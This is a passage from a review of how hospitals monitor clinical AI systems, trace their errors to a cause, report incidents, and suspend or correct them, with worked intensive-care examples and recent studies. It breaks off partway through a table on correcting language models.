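*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a 2026 systematic review, found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks emphasised that hospitals should monitor AI. There is much less evidence on how to do so.

Andersen and colleagues searched for every publication up to November 2023 that described a specific way to monitor clinical AI, and found 39. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported testing or using the method in clinical practice. Accuracy measures such as sensitivity appeared in 27, but calibration appeared in only six and fairness between patient groups in three. The reviewers found one official guideline, which gave little specific advice and seemed to rely on correct outcomes always being available.

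The number of publications was already rising quickly, and more have appeared since. But hospitals that installed AI before 2024 had very little tested guidance, and many probably still use the routines they devised then.

Interviews suggest that monitoring routines are often basic. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a 2025 study, reports that most of the institutions it studied monitored their models ad hoc. A senior informatics doctor at a large academic hospital recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was to check each model once a year. With annual checks, a decline in a model's performance might go unnoticed for almost a year.

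Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure comes from a 2024 review of the agency's public documents on 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, where reviewers found a prospective study for post-market surveillance for 62 of the devices.

That figure is narrower than it sounds in the later paper. A manufacturer may have a surveillance plan that the public document does not mention, and the figure does not cover monitoring by hospitals. About three-quarters of the devices were for radiology, so it provides little evidence about intensive care. It does show that a hospital usually cannot learn from the FDA's public documents how a manufacturer will monitor its product.

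The survey in which 58% of American hospitals reported monitoring AI in 2024 gives a better idea of hospitals' own practice, although a brief yearly check could count as monitoring. Money is a large part of the problem. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American nonprofit, says that most health systems do not yet have the staff or funding to monitor AI comprehensively. It describes organisations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. This combination is sensible, but a small hospital may not employ a data scientist.

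Accreditation may put more pressure on hospitals to monitor their AI. According to the 2026 paper *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, the Joint Commission's new certification for responsible AI covers an organisation's ability to monitor safety and performance.

### A procedure from radiology

Radiologists have more experience with AI than most specialties, and their procedure is simple enough for a hospital without a statistics team. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, sets out four steps for British hospitals:

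1. List every AI device, with its maker, current version and installation dates.
2. Decide what to monitor, covering the people who use the device, the process around it and the product itself.
3. Collect data, including how often the AI and clinicians disagree.
4. Act on problems, by reporting incidents and working with the supplier.

The equipment that supplies a model's data needs monitoring as well as the model. The college describes a mammography site where the share of women flagged for recall by a breast-screening AI tripled, to nearly half, after a routine upgrade to the X-ray system's software. Nobody had changed the AI, but the upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images. The team fixed the problem by setting a new threshold for the upgraded system. An intensive care unit could have the same problem after replacing its monitors or blood gas analysers, and a daily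 check of the alert rate would catch a change that large almost immediately.

The college's detailed example is an audit of software that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, a dangerous complication in patients on ventilators. In the simpler version, staff review every X-ray that the AI flagged and calculate the positive predictive value. This takes little work but cannot find collapsed lungs that the AI missed. In the fuller version, a computer searches the radiologists' reports for collapsed lungs, and experts review every case in which the report differs from the AI's result.

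Even the fuller version misses errors that the AI and the radiologist share, because nobody reviews the cases on which they agree. Adding a small random sample of those cases to the review would fix this. The audit can also measure what the AI contributes. If experts confirm 50 collapsed lungs during a silent phase, and the AI flagged four that the radiologists missed, it could have improved detection by 4 in 50, or 8%.

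The college suggests, as an example of a trigger, a targeted review if disagreement rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. With 100 cases in each audit, a rise from three disagreements to eight could easily be chance, but the same percentage rise with 1,000 cases in each would almost certainly be real. The college leaves the sample size to each department, which is reasonable given how much workloads vary, but a small unit could find itself investigating random variation.

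The accuracy of AI warnings is harder to check in intensive care than in radiology. An X-ray stays the same after treatment, so an expert can look at it a month later and decide whether the lung had collapsed. But when a patient flagged for sepsis gets antibiotics and stays well, no expert can say for certain what would have happened without them. An intensive care unit can copy the college's inventory, checks on people and process, and vigilance after upgrades, but it also needs a method such as that of Feng and colleagues to judge the accuracy of its warnings.

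### Monitoring language models by capability

Most of these methods assume that a model makes one kind of prediction. But a hospital may use the same language model to summarise a patient's stay, draft notes from a conversation and write discharge instructions, and add new uses every month. Kellogg and colleagues argue that monitoring each task separately is impractical and can miss faults the tasks share. They propose grouping tasks by the capability they rely on, such as summarising, translating or extracting information.

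They also argue that the usual idea of drift fits general language models badly. A sepsis model gets worse as patients become less like those in its training data, but nobody trained a general language model for a particular task in a particular group of patients. Its performance may instead change because of a new prompt, outdated medical knowledge or an unannounced update by the vendor.

In one hypothetical example, summaries for three different tasks occasionally leave out information. Each task has too few errors to stand out. When the hospital reviews the errors from all three tasks together, it finds that they occur when the input is too long, and it can shorten the input for each task.

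Combining counts across tasks can make a fault easier to detect. Suppose each of three tasks produces 1,000 summaries a month, with five serious omissions in a normal month, and a fault raises this to nine in every task. A single task would have nine or more omissions by chance about one month in 15, so the supervisor might reasonably ignore the increase. The combined total would rise from 15 to 27, and a total that high would occur by chance only about one month in 300.

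Combining tasks can also hide a fault. If omissions rose from 5 to 12 in the intensive care summaries alone, a rise that large would happen by chance in about one month in 180. The combined total would rise only from 15 to 22, which happens by chance in about one month in 19. The supervisor should therefore keep a chart for each high-risk task as well as the combined one. Kellogg and colleagues accept that some high-risk uses, such as treatment recommendations without a human check, need their own monitoring.

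Their proposal has other weaknesses, several of which they acknowledge. There is no agreed, complete list of capabilities, and the same correction may not work for every task that relies on the same capability. The figures would also leave out chatbots that staff use privately. The example of the long inputs is imaginary, and the paper does not test whether monitoring by capability finds more faults in a real hospital.

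There are also far too many outputs for people to read. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a second language model screen them and that people review the ones it flags. The second model can make mistakes too, so the hospital has to check its judgements regularly. People also need to read a random sample of the unflagged summaries, because otherwise they will never find errors that both models overlooked, such as a missing drug allergy.

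In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) organise evaluation around the user's task, such as summarising notes for a patient's discharge. Nearly all of them work for Google, which sells AI models. They combine standard tests, grading by a second model and expert review. They prefer the second model to come from a different family, which should make shared errors less likely. They warn that waiting for complaints is unlikely to be enough, and that users change how they write prompts as they gain experience.

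In an intensive care unit, monitoring by the user's task is probably better for deciding which errors matter. Omitting an allergy from a summary could kill a patient, while omitting a physiotherapy visit probably would not, but a general measure of summarising would count each as one missing fact. Monitoring by capability is more useful for tracing a fault across a whole hospital. A hospital can do both by labelling each output in its event log with the task and the capability involved.

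Hospitals with limited staff can start with less monitoring. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* programme, which covers AI across the health system, piloted its approach on software that drafts notes from clinicians' conversations with patients. The team looked for possible measures in earlier studies and aimed for a first set that was feasible to collect and focused on immediate priorities such as safety, equity and the effect on clinicians' work.

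## Tracing an error to its cause

To find out why a monitoring chart shows more false alerts, or why a patient got worse after a change of dose, investigators have to go back to individual cases and compare what each person and machine recorded. They also have to work in the right order, because some evidence disappears as staff treat the patient or equipment overwrites its memory.

### A wrong dose of noradrenaline

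In a hypothetical case, a man with sepsis is receiving noradrenaline at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and his average arterial pressure is 72 millimetres of mercury. At 02:05 a nurse lowers his bed by 30 centimetres. The pressure sensor is clamped to a pole beside the bed, so it is now 30 centimetres too high. Because a fluid-filled tube connects the sensor to the artery, each extra centimetre of height lowers the reading by about 0.74 millimetres of mercury, and the monitor shows 50 instead of 72.

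The unit's treatment recommender runs every 30 minutes. At 02:10, 02:40 and 03:10 it suggests a higher dose of noradrenaline, and the doctor accepts each time. By 03:30 the dose is 0.25 and the monitor shows a blood pressure of 66, just above the target of 65, but the man's real pressure is 88. At 04:20 his heartbeat becomes fast and irregular, which too much noradrenaline can cause. A nurse measures his pressure with an arm cuff, gets 88 and notices the problem with the sensor.

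Staff protect the patient first. The nurse moves the sensor to heart level. The doctor treats the heart rhythm and lowers the noradrenaline in steps, because stopping it suddenly could make blood pressure collapse. Staff also stop using the recommender for this patient until someone knows what went wrong.

Next, staff preserve the record. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose a review procedure modelled on the meetings where surgeons discuss deaths and complications. The event log already contains much of the evidence they would keep, but not the clinical situation or how the screen presented the output. In this case staff should also save the monitor's minute-by-minute trace and the pump's history, which the machines may soon overwrite. A colleague can photograph the sensor before the nurse moves it, if that causes no delay. Bedside clinicians start the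 review and write down what happened, but Mui and colleagues do not expect them to investigate the software. A specialist adds the technical details later.

The specialist then reruns the same version of the model, in its saved state from that night, on the inputs in the event log. With a pressure of 50, the model again recommends 0.15. When the specialist changes only the pressure, to 72, the model recommends staying at 0.10, so the false reading was enough to change the recommendation.

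If the first rerun had given a different answer, the log might have recorded the wrong version or left out an input. Some models' answers also vary by chance. A language model that left an allergy out of a summary may include it next time, so the specialist should rerun it many times. Even if the allergy appears in all 20 reruns, the model could still omit it up to about 14% of the time.

The investigators can now follow the error from the patient to the dose.

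| Check | Question | Record to consult | Finding in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Was the reading right? | Cuff measurement, monitor trace | No; it dropped by 22 within a minute of the bed moving |
| Data feed | Did the model receive what the monitor measured, for the right patient? | Monitor trace, logged inputs | Yes; both give 50 at 02:09 |
| Model | Did it respond sensibly to that input? | Rerun of the saved version | It behaved as designed, but ignored how suddenly the pressure fell |
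| Display | What did the doctor see? | Logged output, copy of the screen | The correct output, with no sign of the sudden fall |
| Clinician's action | What did the doctor do? | Audit log, pump history, interview | Accepted within 20 seconds, from another room |
| Workflow | Why did nobody notice for two hours? | Written procedures, staff rota, interviews | No rule to check the sensor after moving a bed |

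The fault would have been in the data feed if the monitor had stored 72 while the event log held 50. It would have been in the display if the log had held a recommendation of 0.15 but the screen had shown 0.25.

The investigators should finish the list even after finding the displaced sensor, because it explains the false reading but not why that reading led to three increases in dose. The system supervisor should also search the log for similar cases. Suppose a month of records contains 14 sudden falls in pressure that led to a recommendation to raise the dose, and nine of them ended as abruptly as they began. Those nine were probably sensor problems too, so other patients would be at risk even if this doctor never repeated the mistake.

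### Dividing the blame

The recommender may have contributed less to the overdose than it seems. A doctor who saw a pressure of 50 on the monitor might have raised the dose without any software. If the unit makes doctors enter their own dose before they see the recommendation, the record helps separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the false reading. For example, if the doctor entered 0.13 and changed it to 0.15 after seeing the recommendation, the recommendation probably accounted for 0.02 of the first increase and the false reading for the other 0.03. The extra noradrenaline also may or may not have caused the irregular heartbeat, because sepsis alone can cause one.

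Mui and colleagues warn against forcing a choice between blaming the software and blaming the clinician. They ask where risk entered and how it spread, and sort each case by its trigger, mechanism, effect on care and corrective action. Here, the trigger was a lowered bed, the mechanism was a recommender that treated an implausible fall in blood pressure as real, and the effect was too much noradrenaline. The corrective action needs a named owner and a deadline, and the reviewers should be independent of the people who built or sold the system.

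A model can still be at fault when its input is wrong. In one test case, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks for more methotrexate, and her pill bottle says to take it daily. People with arthritis take this drug weekly, and a daily dose can kill. The language model recommended the daily dose. The label was wrong, but a competent pharmacist would have questioned it, just as an experienced nurse would question a pressure that fell by 22 in a minute.

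Some failures occur even when the model works as intended. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical example in which software moves abnormal brain scans to the top of a radiologist's list, but only for adults. A child with a bleed in the brain has a scan. The radiographer sees the abnormality but says nothing, assuming that the software will flag it, and the report comes hours late. Someone who examined only the model would find no fault. The delay happened because staff had not been told that the software covered only adults, and had stopped pointing out abnormalities themselves, a check that used to work.

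The evidence for the procedure that Mui and colleagues propose is thin. Two reviewers classified five written cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. But all five cases came from outpatient care, the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, and nobody has yet tested the procedure prospectively. The procedure's handling of missing evidence is still worth copying. If nobody can establish which version of the AI ran, reviewers continue the review and record the gap as a finding that someone has to fix.

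### The Bern pilot

The University Hospital of Bern has investigated a real system in this way. Its early-warning model, BEACON, was trained on the records of more than 55,000 intensive care patients and predicts failure of the circulation or the lungs. Circulatory failure here means a lactate above 2 millimoles per litre together with either low blood pressure or drugs to support the circulation. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The hospital is running a randomised trial of whether BEACON's alerts help patients. The 212 patients in the pilot by Noori and colleagues were all in the group with alerts.

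#### Alarms after admission

Doctors and nurses had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived, and 16.5% of all logged alarms did come in the first hour after admission. These early alarms did little to identify who was in danger. The alarm rate in that hour was 16.4% among patients who later developed organ failure and 17.4% among those who stayed stable.

Noori and colleagues think the likely reasons are that new patients are unstable and the model has little data on them. A doctor is usually at the bedside then, so the hospital stopped sending doctors alerts during a patient's first hour. That seems sensible, although the rule also hides any correct alerts in that hour. The paper does not report whether patients did better or worse afterwards.

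#### Falling risk from old results

The log also showed a fault that nobody at the bedside had noticed. The team looked at records from the eight hours before circulatory failure, when the predicted risk should have been high. The average prediction was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

Noori and colleagues conclude that the model partly uses recent testing as a sign that doctors are worried, much as Epic's first sepsis model relied on clinicians' orders. In the training data, nobody was usually worried about a patient who had gone a day without a lactate test. But a test can also be missing because the unit is busy or a sample was lost. A nurse could reasonably take a falling score as good news even if the only change was that the last lactate result had become older.

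The developers had anticipated this problem and tested for it before deployment by altering their test data to imitate measurements taken at regular intervals. They found only a minor effect. However, they had labelled moments with no lactate or blood pressure measurement "ambiguous" and left them out of both training and testing, although the live system had to give a score at every moment. If 100 of 1,000 moments had no recent lactate result and the model failed on most of them, a test that left out those 100 could still give an excellent result on the other 900.

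The comparison of averages also has a weakness, because the records with old lactate results came from different moments, and partly from different patients, than those with fresh ones. Only 72 patients contributed records to the analysis of impending failure. A stronger test would be to change only the age of the lactate result in each record and rerun the model. If the prediction still fell from 0.18 to near 0.01, that would show that the age of the result was responsible.

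#### More tests after alarms

Patients had a new lactate test within four hours after 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods without an alarm in the same patients. After adjustment for the time since the last test, the rate of testing was 1.84 times as high after an alarm, with a plausible range of 1.29 to 2.62. The team counted only alarms that followed at least eight hours without one, so that repeated alarms would not distort the result.

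This does not prove that the alarms prompted the tests. A fall in blood pressure could set off an alarm and also lead the doctor to order a test, even if the doctor never saw the alarm. Adjusting for the last test does not remove this problem.

The trial could help settle the question if the hospital also stores BEACON's hidden alarms for the comparison group. If 74% of hidden alarms were also followed by a test, the alerts would have had no effect on testing. If only 60% were, the alerts probably caused the increase.

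Whether alarms prompt tests also matters for the fault with old results. If they do, patients with an alarm get fresh results for the model to use. Patients without one may go untested and their scores may fall further, so an early miss could make later misses more likely.

#### Differences by sex and age

BEACON ranked patients by risk less accurately among women than among men. Its AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men, and its AUROC for respiratory failure was 0.87 for women and 0.89 for men. The AUROC for respiratory failure also fell with age, from 0.97 in patients under 50 to 0.82 in those aged 65 or over.

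These figures show where the problem is but not what causes it. The model may have learned less about women, or the women in the unit may have had illnesses that are harder to predict. Older patients may also be harder to rank because more of them are seriously ill. To choose between such explanations, the team would need to compare men and women with similar illnesses and similar amounts of data.

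A cumulative sum chart tracked the gap between the sexes over successive 18-day periods. For circulatory failure, the gap in AUROC peaked at 0.311 in early February 2026. The cumulative sum reached 0.231, just over its warning limit of 0.225, and then fell. Noori and colleagues attribute the spike to small numbers, and they are probably right. The pilot included 64 women, or about ten per period, so one or two unusual patients could have moved the result. The limit was also unreliable, because the team had estimated normal variation from two periods. A supervisor should investigate such a warning, but should not conclude from it that the model had become biased in February.

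### From a changed input to a cause

A clearer example of cause and effect comes from outside intensive care. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to predict which patients with chronic illnesses will need hospital treatment. In mid-2023 its monitoring system detected a change in the results of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. Noori and colleagues report that investigators traced the change to March, when the central laboratory switched to a new test kit.

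The matching date made the kit a likely cause. The team then ran the model with and without a correction for the new kit to measure how much the change affected predictions. After 18 months, the predicted risk had moved by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. The fault had little effect because the model did not rely heavily on that test. An intensive care unit that changes its method for measuring lactate could run the same comparison and might find a much larger effect.

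### What explanations can prove

Many systems can score how much each input influenced an output. The Bern team logged such scores with each prediction. These scores are useful for deciding where to look first, but they are weak evidence of why an output was wrong.

Suppose a very simple recommender suggests more noradrenaline when this score exceeds 0.5:

0.04 × (65 − pressure) + 0.1 × (lactate − 2)

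With a pressure of 50 and a lactate of 2.4, the score is 0.60 + 0.04, or 0.64. The explanation would correctly attribute 94% of the score to the pressure. But the explanation would be the same if the patient's pressure really were 50 and he urgently needed the drug. Only a measurement from outside the model, such as the cuff reading, can distinguish the two cases.

Influence scores are not much better at revealing a bad rule. For BEACON, a score might show that an old lactate result lowered the predicted risk. Someone would recognise this as a fault only if they knew that doctors test the patients who worry them and that an untested patient can deteriorate. Averaging the scores across all records could also make the age of the result look unimportant if age matters only in the few records with very old results. When several inputs carry nearly the same information, such as average and peak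 blood pressure, a method may divide the influence between them fairly arbitrarily.

Investigators should be even more cautious with a language model's written account of its reasoning, because the text can sound convincing without describing how the model reached its answer. They should treat any explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the input it cites and rerunning the model. Even if the test supports the explanation, it accounts for only one step in the error. It may show, for example, that a reading of 50 produced the recommendation, but not why the reading was 50 or why the doctor trusted the recommendation.

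### The heart unit that lost its monitoring data

Sometimes the fault lies entirely in the equipment that carries the data. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) analyses an infrastructure failure in a heart intensive care unit on 18 January 2026. No AI system was involved.

The unit's central monitoring system lost its connection to its server at about 11:00 and again at about 13:00. While disconnected, it neither displayed nor stored patients' data. Staff received no alert and found out at 16:00, when they tried to review the recordings. A specially trained member of staff followed the restart instructions, but the command had no effect and the screen froze. The IT department then restarted the main computer.

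The investigation found no confirmed harm to patients. But a dangerous heart rhythm could have gone unnoticed, and the recordings needed to check for one are missing.

Jabin classified the incident with five safety frameworks, each of which drew attention to something different.

| Framework | What it brought out |
|---|---|
| International Classification for Patient Safety | Lost information, late detection and the potential for severe harm |
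| Health Information Technology Classification System | A lost connection, then a failed restart, affecting many patients at once |
| SEIPS 2.0, a model of how people, tasks and tools interact | Staff could neither watch patients centrally nor review their data, and depended on IT to recover |
| Sittig and Singh's sociotechnical model | No alert for a lost connection, no backup system and no response to the restart command |
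| HFACS-Healthcare, a classification of human and organisational factors | No unsafe act by staff; weak oversight of the system and poor planning for failure |

All five frameworks pointed to the system and the organisation rather than the staff. But Jabin applied them to the same short report, so their agreement is not five separate pieces of evidence. None of them explains why the server connection failed. Classifying the error helps a hospital see what else needs fixing, such as the missing alert, but an engineer still has to find the technical fault.

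An AI system that took its data from that server would have received nothing for part of the day. Depending on its design, it might have stopped or kept producing scores from old measurements. An investigator who saw only the scores could easily have blamed the model, which is a good reason to check the sensor and the data feed first.

### Reporting to manufacturers and regulators

Hundreds of hospitals may use the same product, so when one finds a fault, the manufacturer and the regulator need to know. In the United States, hospitals must report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown, according to *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply* in the Code of Federal Regulations. Both types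 of report are due within 10 working days. Hospitals also send the FDA an annual summary by 1 January, according to the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts.

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They generally have 30 days, or five working days if they need to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

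Britain defines an incident more broadly, including events that almost caused an injury or that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to report these to the national regulator through its Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the vendor does. It also suggests asking vendors whether they will supply the software version and error logs for a report, and whether they tell customers about incidents at other hospitals.

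The American reports contain little that would help trace an error to its cause. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. All of them lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date (compared with 22% for medical devices in general) and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation (compared with 13%). Nearly two-thirds concerned two kinds of product, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, so the reports also contain little about intensive care.

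The categories can also mislead. Only two reports recorded a death, and in both the family said the device was not to blame. In another case, the manufacturer reported an injury after its heart analysis missed a patient's disease, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports without knowing how often people used each device. A product with many reports may have many users, or a manufacturer that is careful about reporting problems.

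The most serious gap concerns problems such as poor calibration, which are not malfunctions in the ordinary sense. Babic and colleagues point out that these problems appear only across a group, for example when a model gives 100 patients an 80% risk of a disease and only 30 have it. BEACON's falling scores were a fault of this kind, because no single score was obviously wrong and typically the only effect was that an alarm didn't sound. A system built around individual events would probably have missed it.

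Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 AI devices had been recalled. They combined American reports with safety notices from 18 European countries. The most common problem among the recalled devices was "usage", recorded for 12, followed by software for 11 and output for 10. "Usage" means that people did not use the device as the manufacturer expected. The code does not show whether they were careless or the design made the mistake likely, which a hospital would need to know. Nine of the recalled devices had reports coded "insufficient information".

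Even finding the relevant reports is difficult. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* describes researchers having to screen reports by hand, partly because the standard device names include no codes for AI. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to adapt its reporting system to problems such as drift, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The FDA planned to move its device reports into a new database in May 2026, but the reports will still be incomplete if reporters leave fields blank.

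Hospitals can send better reports than the forms require. For the noradrenaline case, a useful report would include the recommender's version, the false reading of 50, the recommended dose and the result of rerunning the model with 72. It would also include the nine similar events in a month and how many recommendations the system made in that time. The manufacturer could then search for sudden falls in pressure at its other customers' hospitals. If the report contained only "wrong dose recommended, user error suspected", the manufacturer would have little reason to search.

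## Stopping, correcting and updating the system

Once investigators know why a system went wrong, someone has to decide how much of it to stop. In the noradrenaline case, rejecting the next bad dose would protect one patient for half an hour. Suspending the recommender would protect every patient, but the unit would also lose the recommender's good advice.

### Five interventions, from narrow to wide

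The table lists the options for the invented 20-bed unit, using the powers that the unit gave its staff earlier.

| Intervention | Who decides | Trigger | Care in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one output | Bedside nurse or doctor on duty | The output does not suit the patient | The doctor's own decision |
| Change the alert threshold | Clinical lead, within agreed limits | Too many false alerts or missed cases, though the model still ranks patients well | Ordinary observations for patients who no longer trigger an alert |
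| Restrict use | Hospital AI committee | Errors cluster in one group of patients or one situation | Doctors decide unaided in those cases |
| Return to an earlier version | Clinical lead, if the committee has approved that version | A fault appears after an update | The earlier version |
| Suspend | Doctor on duty in an emergency, otherwise the clinical lead | Failed data feed, serious harm, or a fault nobody can explain | The unit's protocol from before the system |

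The recommender's log contained 14 sudden falls in blood pressure in a month, nine of them probably caused by sensor problems. The best response to this fault is to restrict the software. It could withhold its advice after any fall of more than 15 millimetres of mercury within a minute, until a nurse has checked the sensor. The rule would apply about once every two days. In the other five falls, which were probably real, the doctor would have had to choose a dose without advice, as intensive care doctors did before the software existed. The clinical lead should suspend the recommender until someone has tested the restriction, because the unit can manage without it.

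Raising an early-warning model's alert threshold in response to complaints reduces false alerts but makes the model miss more cases. If the model has started to rank patients badly, changing the threshold will not correct the ranking.

Returning to an earlier version works only if that version can still read current data. If the laboratory renamed its lactate test in May, a version from April may find no lactate results. The unit can catch such problems early by running the old version silently for some weeks after each update.

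If a system learns every night, the unit also has to remove the data that caused an error. Suppose a laboratory fault starts doubling lactate results on 3 March and staff discover it on 10 March. The unit can restore the saved state from 2 March, but the system will learn the same error again if the wrong results stay in the training data.

Suspension can be the hardest of the five to carry out. At a discussion the MHRA, Britain's medical device regulator, held in February 2026, participants warned that going back to working without AI may be unrealistic once staffing and routines have changed around a system (*Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*).

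Suppose nurses in the 20-bed unit used to screen every patient for sepsis every four hours. At three minutes per patient, this took six hours of nursing time a day. After installing the early-warning model, managers cut screening to once every 12 hours, which takes two hours a day. Suspending the model safely would immediately require four more hours of nursing time a day. A unit that has not planned where those hours will come from may keep a faulty model running because it lacks the staff to resume the extra screening.

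### Fallback and handover in closed-loop devices

A recommender can stop without changing what the patient is receiving, but a closed-loop device is already giving treatment, so its designers must decide what happens to that treatment when the device detects a fault. FDA's nonbinding guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) uses the term "fallback mode" for the state the device then enters.

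In a hypothetical case, a pump adjusts noradrenaline to hold a patient's blood pressure at 65 mmHg. For an hour it has given about 0.12 micrograms per kilogram per minute. At 03:00 the tube to the pressure sensor starts to come loose and the readings fall. The pump has raised the dose to 0.20 by the time it detects the fault at 03:10. If it stopped, the patient's pressure could collapse within minutes. If it held the dose at 0.20, it would continue an overdose caused by false readings. Returning to 0.12 and sounding an alarm is probably the safest choice, but only for a short time, because the patient's needs may change while the pump has no reliable reading.

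The FDA gives a similar example, in which a device that loses its sensor continues at a preset level and alerts the user. To take over safely, the clinician needs to know how much drug the patient has received, how the vital signs have changed, why the device switched mode and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt staff to enter any doses they gave in the meantime. Otherwise a sedation pump might count only the doses it delivered and give more to a patient who has already had enough.

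Designers also have to allow for the time people take to respond. If a nurse needs three minutes to leave another patient and reach the pump, the fallback has to stay safe for at least three minutes.

A device that works perfectly can hide a patient's decline. If a patient is bleeding internally, the pump might raise noradrenaline from 0.05 to 0.25 over two hours and keep the pressure at 66, so a monitor set to sound below 60 would stay silent. The FDA therefore recommends showing current and past doses, with alarms where necessary, and warning users when a device nears its limits. An alarm on a rising noradrenaline dose would alert staff long before the pressure fell.

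INTELLiVENT-ASV, the closed-loop ventilator mode in the Dutch and Swiss trial, gradually reduces its support as the patient recovers. It restores the previous level if the patient then breathes too little or stops breathing, if oxygen falls, or if the circulation becomes unstable. It does the same when a patient fails an automated test of breathing with minimal help, and it logs the changes.

The Bottom Line reports that the typical patient assigned to the device spent 96% of ventilated hours in that mode. The other 4% is about three hours for someone ventilated for 80 hours, so staff still needed to be able to run the ventilator themselves. The trial excluded patients whose oxygen sensors would be unreliable, for example after carbon monoxide poisoning, and patients with a body mass index above 40 or certain nerve and muscle diseases. A hospital should start with the same restrictions, because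 the trial provides no evidence that the device is safe for those patients.

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* lists deaths, time on the ventilator and dangerously low oxygen among its outcomes, but not how quickly or well staff took over from the device. The trial is good evidence that the device is safe with expert staff nearby, but weaker evidence about its safety in a unit where few people remember how to work without it.

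### Whether staff keep the skills to take over

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

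Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. The 19 doctors averaged 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas did not change significantly. Even if the software caused the fall, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, a habit that might be easier to reverse.

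*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a single-centre Japanese study from 2021 to 2023, found no sign of deskilling, as doctors maintained their detection performance.

This evidence is a reason for concern about intensive care, but it does not show that the same loss of skill happens there. Spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from adjusting a ventilator, and the colonoscopists still did the whole procedure themselves. A closed-loop device takes over the task, so staff may lose more practice than the Polish doctors did. But intensive care staff work in teams, and one person who has kept the skill can help the rest.

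A unit can estimate how much practice its staff will get. A nurse who spends 1,000 hours a year with patients on closed-loop ventilators would get about 40 hours in other modes if those modes made up 4% of the time, and fewer if most of those hours fell on colleagues' shifts. The FDA suggests training sessions that let people experience automation failures and their own complacency. Twice a year, a unit could disconnect a sensor during a mannequin exercise and record how long staff take to notice and whether the ventilator settings they choose are safe.

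It could also schedule some manual ventilation. The Dutch and Swiss trial found no difference in patients' main outcomes between the device and careful manual care, so in an expert unit this would probably do patients little harm.

### Correcting a language model

A doctor's rejection of a sepsis alert does not affect the alert model's next output, but a language model that follows a patient over several days can read the doctor's objection and change its later advice. In an audit published in November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether these changes make the advice safer.

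The researchers used 300 cases: 96 heart patients from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from an American hospital database and 108 teaching cases from several specialties. Seven AI systems worked on the Chinese cases and four on the others. All the cases were replayed from records, so none of the advice was used to treat patients. At each stage of a case, the system received only the results available by then and had to recommend tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. Clinicians rated how much harm a sample of the decisions could have caused, and senior physicians settled large disagreements.

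Of the runs on Chinese hospital cases that reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 76.2% for the American cases and 39.6% for the teaching cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially harmful decision. The most common failure was omitting an urgent action. A hospital that checked only the diagnosis at discharge would miss most of these problems.

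Chen and colleagues tested correction by stopping cases at the system's first error and continuing each one with different kinds of feedback, including a bare instruction to reconsider and a statement of the problem, the right action and the reason for it. Clinicians then rated the results for 150 errors.

| | Bare rejection | Specific correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
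| Resolved, with an acceptable next decision and no serious potential harm | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated unsafe element within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

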